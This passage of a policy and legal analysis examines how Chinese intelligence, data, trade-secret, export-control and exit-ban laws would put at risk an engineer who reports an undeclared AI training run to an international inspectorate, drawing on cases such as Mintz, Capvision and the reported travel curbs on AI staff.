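Working for a foreign company would not remove the risk either. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals employed locally by American firms to assist Chinese intelligence efforts. If an engineer at an American company's Beijing office reported a concern through the company's hotline, the colleague who ran it might have to tell an intelligence officer.

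### Assisting the state during an inspection

An intelligence agency could also ask the engineer herself for help. Suppose inspectors are due to visit the laboratory under the AI agreement. Two days beforehand, an officer asks her to show the inspectors around, note which machines they ask about and report back on the evening of the visit. He also tells her not to mention the conversation.

Several articles would support such a request. Article 12 allows agencies to form cooperative relationships with individuals and commission work from them. Article 14 lets them require help, and Article 7 obliges her to keep the arrangement secret. Article 15 lets agencies protect an officer's identity after a strict approval procedure, so the inspectors might also meet an officer posing as an employee. An agency could also offer her the benefits promised by the law, which include rewards for major contributions,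 compensation for losses, and protection if helping puts her or a close relative in danger.

The breadth of the law matters more in this situation. If intelligence work is limited to the threats in Article 11, the officer should have some reason to think the inspectors are endangering China's interests. Her lawyer could argue that inspectors doing what China had agreed to allow were no threat. On Tanner's reading, the agency wouldn't need to suspect the inspectors of anything, because learning how foreign inspectors work would inform state decisions.

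The text does not address whether an officer could tell her to lie. A duty to "assist" might cover withholding an answer, and an officer could claim that it also covered giving a false one. If China had written the inspectors' right to truthful answers into its own law, she could argue under Article 8 that helping to breach that law would not be lawful intelligence work. Without such a provision, she would have to rely on the general promise to respect her rights.

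She could refuse, but it is unclear whether refusing would count as obstruction. The agency could punish her without settling that question, by recommending that her employer discipline her. If she agreed and then told the inspectors about the request, she would risk a charge of passing secrets or intelligence abroad and, if the request was a state secret, the penalties in Article 29.

China has never hosted inspectors under an AI agreement, so there is no record of how its agencies would treat the staff who met them. How often any of this would happen can only be inferred. But the law's text contains these powers, and a government that had ordered a forbidden run would have a strong reason to use them.

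### Whether a foreign recipient would believe her

Foreign distrust of Chinese citizens and companies is well documented. A questioner in a Canadian parliamentary hearing, recorded by openparliament.ca, described the law as compelling "all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad" to collaborate with agents of the state on request. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says the Communist Party announced in 2017 that it would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets. The law does not mention stealing, and Daum's objections apply to both descriptions. But the article is probably right that foreign targets responded by examining the behaviour of Chinese citizens and companies more closely. Tanner had predicted in 2017 that the law would drive "wedges of mistrust" between foreigners and their Chinese partners.

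No source shows how an inspectorate would treat an insider report from China, so the effect on the engineer's credibility is an inference. The effect would probably depend on what she told the inspectorate.

If intelligence officers could secretly instruct laboratory staff, reassuring statements would lose the most value. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of staff at a compliant laboratory would tell an inspector that nothing was wrong. At a laboratory that was breaking the agreement, 60% of staff might say the same if they could speak freely, out of loyalty or ignorance. A single reassurance would then be about 1.6 times as likely at the compliant laboratory, making it weak evidence of compliance. If intelligence officers had instructed the staff at the second laboratory, 95% of them might give the reassurance too, and it would then provide no evidence of compliance. Because the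 instruction would be secret, an inspector might have to discount reassurances even from staff whom nobody had approached.

An accusation is more credible. In variant B the government would have little reason to order an employee to expose its own violation. In variant A it might want to expose a company that had defied it, but the report could still be true. An agency could also send a false report to learn how inspectors communicate with sources or to draw the inspectors away from another site. The inspectorate would have to consider this possibility, especially if a source could offer no documents.

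Inspectors who doubted the insider's motives could still check her logs against the site's power use or the chips they found there, which would reduce the need to trust her. But they would probably ask her for more evidence, and further exchanges would make a finding of collusion under the Counter-Espionage Law more likely. Foreign distrust could therefore raise her legal risk as well as make her report less persuasive.

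Leaving China might not restore her credibility. Lawyers disagree about whether the law applies abroad. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in an opinion that Huawei submitted in 2018 to calm foreign concerns, said that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China were not subject to the law's territorial jurisdiction. The Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law applied to all Chinese citizens and could apply to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, though it based this on an English translation and principles of international law. Carlsson agrees that the duty applies to citizens abroad. She also thinks that citizenship matters less in practice than whether a person still has relatives or property in China, because officials can use them to apply pressure. An engineer who had moved to Geneva and given up her Chinese citizenship might still have parents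 in Hefei, and an inspector would have to ask whether officials had visited them.

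## Data, trade-secret and supply-chain rules, and the raids on consultancies

Even if a court accepted that the engineer's logs contained neither a state secret nor intelligence, she could still break the law by sending them out of China, because other rules protect unclassified data, company secrets and technology. These rules cover different recipients, and some apply to files but probably not to a bare statement that a run of a certain size took place.

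### Data stored in China

The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, regulates how organisations and individuals in mainland China handle data. Article 36 forbids them to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The ban covers all such data, sensitive or not, from a supermarket's sales records to a laboratory's logs.

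English translations differ on which recipients Article 36 covers. The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) has "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body", while DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), from a Stanford University project, refers to the institutions "of foreign countries". DigiChina is closer to the Chinese, which uses the ordinary word for "foreign country" (外国). An inspectorate created by an AI agreement would belong to no single country and would check compliance rather than prosecute anyone, so Article 36 probably doesn't name it as a recipient. That would change if the agreement let each side's own agencies do the inspecting, because an inspector from the US Department of Commerce, which enforces American export controls, would be much easier to describe as foreign law enforcement.

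Article 36 also requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under any treaty China has joined. An AI agreement could therefore create a lawful way for inspectors to get logs, but the authorities would decide what to release, as with state secrets.

Article 36 applies much more clearly to files than to statements, because the law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. If the engineer told an inspector in conversation that a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations had taken place, she would not be handing over a record. An email saying the same thing would be a record, although a new one, and officials could argue that she had copied the figure from data stored in China.

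A second restriction covers "important data". A State Council regulation in force since 2025 defines this roughly as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Ministries and regions write their own catalogues of important data. A higher category, "core data", covers data related to national security and the lifelines of the economy, among other things. Sending important data abroad without following the export rules is a breach, whether the recipient is an inspectorate, a newspaper or a parent company.

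Companies get more warning about "important data" than about state secrets. Under a 2024 rule from the Cyberspace Administration, a company need not submit data for an export security assessment as important data unless the authorities have told the company or announced publicly that the data are important. But the authorities may notify only the company, and an engineer there might never see the notice.

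| Breach | Fine for the violator | Fine for the staff responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Giving data to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; up to 5 million if the consequences are serious | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; up to 500,000 if serious |
| Sending important data abroad | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; up to 10 million if serious | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; up to 1 million if serious |
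| Breaking core-data rules and endangering national interests | 2 million to 10 million yuan | None stated |

The legislature evidently wrote these penalties with companies in mind. An employee who acts against her company's wishes doesn't fit either category of offender well, and officials could treat her as the violator, which would expose her to the larger fines. The articles on these breaches don't provide for imprisonment, but the law refers conduct that amounts to a crime to the criminal courts.

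A railway case shows how collecting ordinary technical data can become a crime against national security. In late 2020 an overseas company asked a Shanghai technology firm to record radio signals along China's rail network, including signals from GSM-R, the system trains use to communicate. The firm's sales director asked its legal department, which replied that nobody could control where the data went and that the project might well endanger national security. A sister company saw no technical problem, the profit was attractive, and the firm went ahead. According to Pu and Wang of the law firm Guantao, this was the first case since the Data Security Law took effect in which the data involved were found to be intelligence, which made it a crime against national security. Staff had bought equipment and measured signals, without stealing any documents. AI training logs are also machine measurements,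 and an engineer who asked a lawyer about them before disclosing them would leave a record that she had seen the risk.

### Company secrets

Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law, added in 2021, is the trade-secret counterpart of Article 111. It covers anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides trade secrets for an overseas organisation or individual. The penalty is up to five years in prison or a fine alone, rising to at least five years in prison if the circumstances are serious, according to the National People's Congress translation in Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Translation of Criminal Law Including IP Provisions*. Fixed prison terms are generally capped at 15 years.

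The defendant in a Shanghai court's first case under the article, a man surnamed Zheng, had worked as a thin-film equipment engineer at a storage company until 2020 and had signed a confidentiality pledge on leaving. He then became a paid expert for a consulting business. In February 2022 he gave a telephone interview arranged through a firm with foreign shareholders, using what he remembered and information from former colleagues. He earned 2,062.40 yuan, a little under $300. State security officers detained him that September, and the court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, although he had confessed and returned the money. China IP Law Update's *Conviction Under China’s Version of the Economic Espionage Act* (2024) translates the court's summary of the case.

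The ordinary trade-secret offence requires serious circumstances, usually a loss to the owner or a gain to the offender of more than 300,000 yuan, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court and Supreme People’s Procuratorate Issue Interpretation* (2025). Zheng gained less than one hundredth of that. The basic offence in Article 219-1 sets no minimum, so a disclosure that would otherwise be a contract dispute can lead to prison if the recipient is foreign.

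Article 219-1 would clearly cover an inspectorate as a recipient. The Shanghai court gave "overseas" about as broad a meaning as it has in the counter-espionage rules, and held that a defendant has the necessary knowledge if they should have known the recipient was overseas and didn't care. China IP Law Update points out that the American offence of economic espionage is narrower, because the beneficiary must be a foreign government or a body it controls. American law punishes thefts that benefit private foreign companies under a separate trade-secret offence.

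A trade secret must be unknown to people in the field, have commercial value and be subject to reasonable confidentiality measures. The logs would almost certainly qualify. The market regulator's trade-secret rules, in force since June 2026, list data, algorithms and code as technical information, and even data from failed experiments can have commercial value (translated in China IP Law Update, *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations*, 2026).

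A bare statement could also qualify as a trade secret, so this rule is more dangerous to the engineer than Article 36. Knowing that a rival had just finished a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would help competitors guess when a new model was coming and how good it would be. In variant A, the company could cite its false label, "chatbot service", as one of its confidentiality measures. Her lawyer would reply that the size of a single run gives a competitor little it can use, and that a company has no legitimate interest in hiding an offence. The second argument is attractive, but the rules' definition of a trade secret does not exclude information about illegal conduct.

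How an insider obtains evidence matters too. The 2025 interpretation treats illegal copying of a trade secret as theft, and obtaining one through unauthorised use of a computer system as electronic intrusion. The 2026 rules also cover sending secrets to an email account or cloud drive that the company doesn't control. An engineer who is authorised to read the logs at work could therefore infringe by forwarding them to herself, even before she contacts an inspector.

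The 2026 rules allow fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases, including those that harm national interests or the public interest. They also forbid inducing a breach of confidentiality with rewards or promises of a job. If an AI agreement offered payment for reports, Chinese regulators would therefore regard the offer itself as an infringement, unless China changed the rule when it joined.

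### Technology exports

China also controls technology exports through two overlapping systems. The first is a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Its restricted list has included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation, since 2020, and the draft catalogue of October 2026 would add more. The second is the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers military and dual-use items and their technical data. This could include a recipe for a controlled step in chip manufacturing.

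The catalogue does not readily apply to an insider report, because the regulations behind it define exporting technology as transferring it abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and an unpaid report to an inspectorate is none of these. The Export Control Law applies more readily, because it also covers a Chinese citizen who provides controlled items to foreign organisations or individuals, even inside China. It could therefore cover providing such items to a foreign inspector at a meeting in Beijing.

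Neither system should cover a bare statement of a training run's size, since nobody could build anything with it. Full logs, however, could show how the laboratory divides a model among 10,000 chips and recovers when some of them fail, which is the kind of know-how an export official might want to keep in China. An inspectorate that needed only the run's size would reduce this risk by not asking for the full logs, but it would then have less evidence to check the claim against.

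In addition to fines, officials can stop a citizen from leaving China over a technology-export violation that may endanger industrial or technological security. They have had this power since September 2026, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

### The 2026 supply-chain provisions

On 31 March 2026 Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Decree No. 834, an 18-article regulation on industrial and supply-chain security. It took effect on publication a week later. Article 13 says the relevant departments are to deal "in accordance with the law" with people who break Chinese laws, regulations or ministry rules while investigating supply chains or collecting information about them inside China.

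Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes Article 13 as an explicit ban on unauthorised information gathering and a direct counter to labour and environmental audits that foreign governments require. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) advises companies to assume that any structured collection of data about a Chinese firm's supply chain, including supplier questionnaires, could attract scrutiny. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) interprets the article as adding no new prohibition and only tying such information gathering to existing laws on national security, data and espionage.

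CMS's reading fits the text better, because Article 13 applies only where someone has broken another rule and sets no penalty of its own. The other firms may still be right about how officials will use it, since singling out an activity in a regulation encourages officials to look for violations there.

Article 13 applies regardless of who receives the information, so collecting it for an inspectorate is no different from collecting it for a competitor. What the information is about matters more. An employee at a chip maker who reported an undeclared order for 50,000 processors would clearly be giving information about a supply chain, even if the report were one sentence long. The engineer's statement about a training run is less clearly about a supply chain, though her logs would show which chips the laboratory had bought. Passing on something she came across at work is also unlikely to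 count as an "investigation". An inspectorate would find it harder to argue this if it asked staff at several companies to help trace chips.

The decree's own penalties are in Article 16, which requires everyone in China to carry out the countermeasures the government adopts under Articles 14 and 15. Those who don't may lose access to government contracts, foreign trade or cross-border data transfers. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Supply Chain Security Regime* (2026) notes that the penalties can include restrictions on individuals' entry, exit and residence.

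Article 14 could affect an insider if China came into conflict with the inspectorate. It allows countermeasures against states and international organisations that discriminate against China or help to harm its supply chains in violation of international law. Beijing might apply it to an inspectorate that found China in breach and recommended cutting off its chip supply. If the government then forbade people in China to cooperate with the inspectorate, an engineer there would violate the ban by having any further contact with it, whatever they said. China already does something similar under its anti-sanctions rules. In August 2026 the commerce ministry placed seven American entities, including a nongovernmental organisation, on a countermeasures list and barred people in China from dealing with them, according to the CMS briefing on export controls.

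### Mintz Group

The closest precedents for an inspectorate asking questions in China are two 2023 actions against firms that sold knowledge to foreign clients. One was against Mintz Group, an American company that does background research on businesses and people, for instance before a merger. In March 2023 the authorities closed its Beijing office and detained five local employees (CNN, 2023). China's foreign ministry said the firm was suspected of illegal business operations.

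The only detailed public allegation came from the Beijing statistics bureau. It found that Mintz had carried out 37 "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval between March 2019 and July 2022. The bureau confiscated 5.34 million yuan in proceeds and fined the firm the same amount, a total of about $1.5 million, according to Insurance Journal (2023). It didn't explain what statistics were involved. Mintz has since closed its Beijing and Hong Kong operations. The release of the detained staff was reported only in March 2025, by outlets including Michigan Public.

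The bureau's published case against Mintz relied on survey rules and did not concern state secrets or espionage. Measures that the national statistics agency issued in 2004 require a company to hold a licence to conduct market or social surveys for overseas clients, and bar overseas organisations from conducting such surveys in China themselves. If an inspectorate put the same questions to staff at ten laboratories, that could look very much like an unlicensed survey, whereas one engineer coming forward unprompted would not.

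Mintz paid the fine, and its Chinese staff were detained, in the longest cases for about two years. It isn't publicly known whether anyone was punished for answering the firm's questions. An inspectorate for an AI agreement would presumably also hire local interpreters and researchers. Treaties often give inspectors immunity, but these local employees would also risk detention if the agreement didn't protect them.

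### Capvision

Capvision, an expert-network firm based in Shanghai and New York, charges clients, often investors, to talk for about an hour with someone who knows an industry from the inside. The expert receives a fee. In May 2023 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that state security officers had raided several Capvision offices. CCTV accused the firm of neglecting its duty to guard against espionage and of taking sensitive projects from overseas clients, some of them closely tied to foreign governments, militaries and intelligence agencies. It also reported that Capvision had received more than $70 million from overseas companies between 2017 and 2020.

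Capvision stayed open and promised publicly to follow national security rules, but one of its experts, a senior researcher surnamed Han at a state-owned enterprise, received six years in prison for supplying state secrets and intelligence overseas, the offence in Article 111. These accusations come from state media and the security services, which had an interest in frightening other experts, and the clients' account is missing.

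Zheng's case may have been part of the same campaign. China IP Law Update suggested that his conviction might be connected with the raids on Capvision or on Bain, a management consultancy, but the court named no companies. Officers had detained him nearly eight months before CCTV's report, so state security was already pursuing paid experts when it publicly targeted the firms.

An expert call closely resembles an inspector's interview, except that the expert is paid. In both, a foreigner asks a well-placed employee specific questions, and the employee answers from memory. Of the two cases, Zheng's is more worrying for a private laboratory's staff, because it involved commercial information and a single call was enough for the overseas offence to apply.

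### Confidentiality agreements and dismissal

Most employees who consider reporting a violation will worry about their jobs long before Article 219-1. The Labour Contract Law lets employers write confidentiality duties into contracts, and an employee who breaks them must compensate the company for its losses. Under the 2026 trade-secret rules, these duties can bind employees who haven't signed anything, if the company has made its requirements clear in its staff rules.

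An employer may also dismiss someone without notice or severance pay for seriously violating its rules. The engineer could challenge the dismissal in labour arbitration and then in court, where the company would have to prove the violation. If she won, she could ask for her job back or take twice the normal severance, which is generally one month's pay for each year worked. For high earners, the law caps the monthly figure at three times the local average wage. If that average were 12,000 yuan, an engineer who earned 100,000 yuan a month and had worked there for three years would get at most 216,000 yuan, which a company hiding an illegal training run could easily afford.

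Chinese trade-secret rules now contain an exception for reporting wrongdoing. Under Article 15 of the 2026 rules, lawfully disclosing a trade secret to state organs, or to statutory bodies with administrative functions, is generally not an infringement if the purpose is to expose illegal acts or protect national security or the public interest. In variant A, a report to the Cyberspace Administration should qualify. The case for this would be stronger if China had written the AI agreement's limit into its own law, because the run would then plainly be illegal, but the public-interest wording might cover the report even without such a law.

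The exception doesn't mention foreign or international bodies, journalists or the public. It is also a ministry rule, which cannot bind a court deciding a criminal case or a dismissal. Courts have had only six months to consider it. They could reach a similar result for domestic reports through the Civil Code, which voids contract terms that offend public order. No known Chinese ruling excuses an employee who gave company secrets to an overseas recipient to expose wrongdoing.

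American law has much the same gap. A 2016 statute protects employees who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but not those who go to a foreign inspector. The European Union's 2016 trade-secrets directive is broader. It covers a person who reveals misconduct to protect the general public interest, and it doesn't specify who must receive the information. China could close its gap by adding the inspectorate to the recipients in Article 15 and making a matching exception to Article 219-1, which would take less drafting than changing the secrecy laws.

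## Travel restrictions on AI and chip staff

The trade-secret exception for reporting wrongdoing covers only Chinese recipients, so an insider who wanted to tell an outside body might wait for a trip abroad. There she could talk to an inspector with less risk that state security officers would overhear or arrest her, and then decide whether to go home, though the trip wouldn't make the report legal. According to press reports, the Chinese authorities have made such trips harder for leading AI staff since 2025. A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 also gives ministries new grounds for keeping people in the country.

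### How the controls grew

In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities advised against such trips but did not ban them outright, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report.

The next reports concerned passport controls at DeepSeek. The correct date is March 2025, when The Information published the original story, but later accounts differ. The Next Web, writing in May 2026, says the controls began "earlier this year" and dates the first known case to March. But it also places that case shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model caused a stir and around the time of the Wall Street Journal report, both in early 2025. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* gives December 2025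 and credits Bloomberg, though the Bloomberg text in ThePrint doesn't give that date. AI Tool Briefing adds that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent firm, held the passports.

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some startup founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling overseas. Before this, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission. The authorities were choosing people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer.

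The text in ThePrint mentions passport custody only for Communist Party officials and senior executives of state-owned enterprises, so it doesn't support The Next Web's statement that the practice had also spread to other private companies. The evidence for an approval rule is therefore better than the evidence that passport custody has spread beyond DeepSeek.

Neither practice is new in China. Nusca (2026) notes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that the authorities have held the passports of academics, public employees and state-enterprise executives for years. The focus on AI is new, as is the extension to private companies, where most of the country's leading AI engineers work.

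The clearest reported exit ban in the industry concerns Manus, an AI start-up that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it for about $2 billion, and in April 2026 Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. While investigating the deal, officials barred two of the co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report that ThePrint cites. The accounts don't give the legal basis for the ban. Manus's move to Singapore didn't protect founders who were in China when the investigation began. Bloomberg's sources said the approval rule for AI staff wasn't necessarily linked to the Manus case.

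On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the controls now covered the families of some executives at AI and chip companies whose work officials regard as a matter of national security. These executives' spouses and children need government approval even for a short trip abroad. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, relays from the report that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of everyone under restriction. A summary on the Ukrainian site Internetua says that, according to two sources, agencies told several specialists about the family rule. It also says that Beijing plans to lengthen the list over time.

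Families of people in sensitive posts had sometimes faced such limits before, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). The September report is also the one that covers the chip industry, but it describes executives and doesn't mention the production and sales staff who might notice an undeclared order of processors.

### What the anonymous sources leave open

Everything known about the approval rule comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Next Web, Nusca, 黃, 吳 and Internetua all repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it. China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May.

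The sources' accounts are plausible, since they extend an old practice to a new industry and fit what the authorities did to the Manus founders. But several facts that matter to an insider are missing:

- how many people are on the list
- which agency decides, and under which law
- how often it refuses a trip
- whether anyone has received the rule in writing
- whether a person can get off the list, for example by changing jobs

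The rule's effect depends mostly on how often officials refuse permission. If they approve nearly every trip, it is in practice a requirement to report travel plans, but if they refuse most trips, it is close to an exit ban. The Next Web says the number of people affected has grown from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers, but it gives no source for that figure.

The reporting may also be skewed towards well-known people. Founders and senior executives are most likely to know a Bloomberg reporter, and a quiet instruction to 200 infrastructure engineers might never reach the press. An engineer therefore can't conclude from these stories that she isn't on a travel restriction list.

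### The legal powers to stop someone leaving

Chinese authorities have many legal powers to stop a citizen at the border. The basic statute is the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012. Article 12 lists the people who may not leave, and its last item allows further grounds set by other laws and regulations. The newest grounds come from the State Council's Order No. 841, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in Chinese and English.

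| Source of the power | Whom it can stop | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit and Entry Administration Law, Art. 12(2) | Suspects and defendants in criminal cases, and people still serving a sentence | The authorities handling the case | Until the case or sentence ends |
| Same law, Art. 12(3) | People in an unfinished civil case | A court | No fixed term |
| Same law, Art. 12(5) | Citizens who may endanger national security and interests | The relevant State Council department | No fixed term |
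| Counter-Espionage Law, Art. 33 | Citizens who might harm national security, or cause major loss to national interests, after leaving | Ministry of State Security | A "certain period", with no maximum |
| Same article | People suspected of espionage | State security organs at provincial level or above | No fixed term |
| State Secrets Law, Art. 45 | Secret-related personnel who lack approval | The relevant departments | While they hold the post |
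| State Secrets Law, Art. 46 | People who have left such a post | Set by secrecy rules | The post-employment secrecy period |
| Order No. 841, Art. 4 | People who served administrative detention for document fraud or illegal border crossing | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty |
| Same article | Citizens whose illegal acts abroad endangered national security and interests | A State Council department or the provincial government | Six months to three years after return |
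| Same article | Citizens who broke export-control or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No fixed term |

Older laws already covered most insiders. An engineer can't leave China once investigators treat her as a suspect under Article 111 of the Criminal Law. Before she becomes a suspect, Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law and Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law allow a ban based on what she might do. Neither article requires a past violation. If she knows about an undeclared training run, an official could argue that she might cause major loss to national interests by talking about it in Geneva.

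In variant A, her employer could use Article 12(3). If it sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, it could ask the court to keep her in China until the case was over. The court would have to agree, but no state security organ would need to be involved.

Anti-corruption investigators have a separate power under the Supervision Law to impose exit bans on the person under investigation and "related persons" to prevent them from fleeing abroad. These bans need provincial-level approval. The law deals with people who exercise public power, so it would matter more to a manager at China Telecom than to an engineer at a private start-up.

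### What Order No. 841 adds

Premier Li Qiang signed the order, which the government announced on 31 July 2026. The official notice, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), dealt mainly with safety alerts for travellers and said only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures". Most foreign coverage focused on those measures.

Article 4 sets a three-year maximum for bans on two of its grounds. One ground covers people who cheated to get travel documents or crossed the border illegally, and has little to do with insider reporting. The other could apply to an engineer who met an inspector abroad and then came home. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes this ground as covering criminal activity overseas, but the Chinese text says "unlawful or criminal" (违法犯罪), so an administrative violation might be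 enough. The text doesn't require a conviction. The government of the engineer's home province can impose the ban once a Chinese embassy or another body has verified what she did.

This power is more useful when officials have too little evidence to charge her, because suspects are already barred from leaving. Suppose officials learned from a diplomat that she had spent an afternoon in the inspectorate's building, but nobody knew what she had said there. To stop her from leaving, the province would still have to find that she had broken some law, but it could do so without a trial.

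Travel bans for technology violations, such as breaching an export rule, have no time limit, whereas someone who forged a visa application can expect to travel again after three years. The 2012 law does require authorities to lift a ban promptly once the reason for it has gone. In a technology case, the reason may be the person's knowledge, which loses its value only as the technology ages.

A report that gave only the run's size probably wouldn't break export controls, but Article 4 also mentions "other regulations" without naming them. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, expect officials to use the order together with rules on data security. They advise technology companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even conversations could transfer controlled technology or data across the border.

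Their advice shows how the order could restrict travel without banning it. They recommend that companies sort staff by sensitivity, apply controls before each trip, keep written records, and define what the traveller may discuss. A cautious company following this advice would question its core engineers before every conference. Managers would then know where each engineer was going and could later compare her trips with what an inspectorate seemed to know.

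Under Article 6, the authority that decides on an exit ban must promptly tell the immigration authorities, and must give the person the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to challenge the decision in writing. It may skip telling the person if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. When border officers enforce a ban, they tell the traveller only what the deciding authority has told them to say.

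Song and Guan describe the order as requiring written notice before a restriction is imposed, but its text doesn't require the notice to come first. Investigators of a suspected leak could almost always use the exception anyway, because the case would concern national security and they wouldn't want to warn their suspect. The engineer might first learn of the ban at passport control. If the officers gave no reason, she would have little to argue in an appeal.

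Article 3 could affect even a traveller whom nobody suspects. When officers check the reasons given in an application to leave, they may ask questions and require documents and "electronic data", and the traveller must cooperate. If the answers are false, officers may refuse to let the person leave. An engineer flying to meet inspectors would have to describe the trip honestly or risk being refused exit. The article also makes anyone who writes an invitation letter responsible for its truth, so a university that invited her to a seminar as cover for the meeting would also break the rule.

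The order also affects the inspectors. China can bar foreigners for one to five years if they give false information to get a visa or at the port of entry. An inspector who entered as a tourist to interview a source would risk this ban. China can also refuse entry to foreigners on its countermeasures lists, so it could keep out individual inspectors by listing them.

### Passport custody

A public authority imposes an exit ban, and border officers enforce it. An employer can prevent an employee from travelling abroad without any such official decision by keeping the employee's passport.

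In discussing public officials, Song and Guan treat an employer's approval of travel as legally separate from a formal exit ban. Failing to get the organisation's approval, or to return a passport it keeps, is generally an internal matter. It becomes a border matter only if a competent authority imposes a formal ban and notifies the immigration authorities. A ministry can also ban a trip that the employer has approved.

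The legal basis for holding passports is weaker for private employees. Public officials are subject to personnel rules about private travel and documents, while a start-up's employees usually have only a contract and perhaps a staff handbook. The Passport Law forbids any organisation or individual to seize a passport illegally. It allows courts, prosecutors, the police, state security organs and supervisory bodies to take one when a case requires it, but doesn't give private companies that power.

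An employee may not feel free to refuse when her employer asks for her passport and mentions state secrets, and DeepSeek's staff reportedly handed theirs over. The company would argue that it seized nothing because she gave it the passport. She might be legally entitled to get it back, but by asking she would reveal to the company that she wanted to travel.

The Next Web calls the passport requirement an informal exit ban without judicial review, which is a fair description of its effect. Passport custody lacks what a formal ban at least has: a deciding authority, a legal ground and, unless officials invoke the exception, a written notice. Custody can also end more easily, because an employer can return the passport without asking a ministry to change its decision.

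In variant A, custody would let the company that is deceiving the state decide whether the engineer can travel. The company could stop her without suspecting her, by refusing leave to everyone who had worked on the run.

### Whether the reported practice fits the law

The State Secrets Law restricts travel based on the post a person holds, even if they have done nothing wrong. Song and Guan's statement that the authorities may not restrict a person from leaving China solely because of their occupation or employer is therefore too broad for Chinese law generally. It is correct for Order No. 841, since every ground in Article 4 requires the person to have done something wrong.

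The controls that Bloomberg describes look much more like those in the State Secrets Law than those in Order No. 841. The authorities reportedly choose people for their importance, and nobody has accused the founders and researchers on the list of breaking an export rule. The controls could be lawful in three ways. Officials may have designated these people as secret-related personnel, in which case Article 45 requires approval. The Ministry of State Security may have made individual decisions under Article 33, or another State Council department may have done so under Article 12(5).

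The last two articles fit badly because they provide for bans, while the reports describe a standing duty to ask permission. Designation as secret-related personnel fits better, but the reports mention none of the vetting or pledges that go with it. The most likely explanation is that agencies are relying on informal instructions. A founder whose company needs licences, computing capacity and government goodwill has good reason to obey them whether or not they have a legal basis.

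The legal basis for the family rule is even harder to identify. 吳 presents Order No. 841 as the legal source for the later tightening, but Article 4 cannot cover a child who knows nothing about the export-control catalogue. Song and Guan say the order doesn't automatically extend restrictions to relatives, although they are discussing applications for residence or nationality abroad, not holidays. Articles 12(5) and 33 are vague enough for an official to argue that a wife's departure would make it easier for her husband to defect and so endanger national interests. That would be a very broad reading, since both articles concern a danger posed by the person who is stopped from leaving.

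The US government has similar powers over some of its citizens. Staff with security clearances generally need approval for private trips abroad, and in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the State Department's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's agents. But an AI researcher in California without a clearance needs no permission to fly to Geneva, whereas the reported Chinese controls apply to private-sector researchers who are not known to have clearances for secret work.

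### What the government says, and the reported motives

The new regulation worried many people who have nothing to do with AI. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident who felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about 15 September. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), called the rules "sweeping travel restrictions".

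Shortly before the order took effect, the Cyberspace Administration replied in an online post that the rules were aimed at those who break the law across borders and not at ordinary people whose trips have a legitimate purpose, according to ABC News. This is broadly true of Article 4, but the statement concerns the published regulation, so it doesn't cover an unpublished list of AI staff. It also leaves officials to decide which reasons for travel are legitimate, and they would be very unlikely to accept a meeting with a foreign inspectorate unless China had agreed to allow one.

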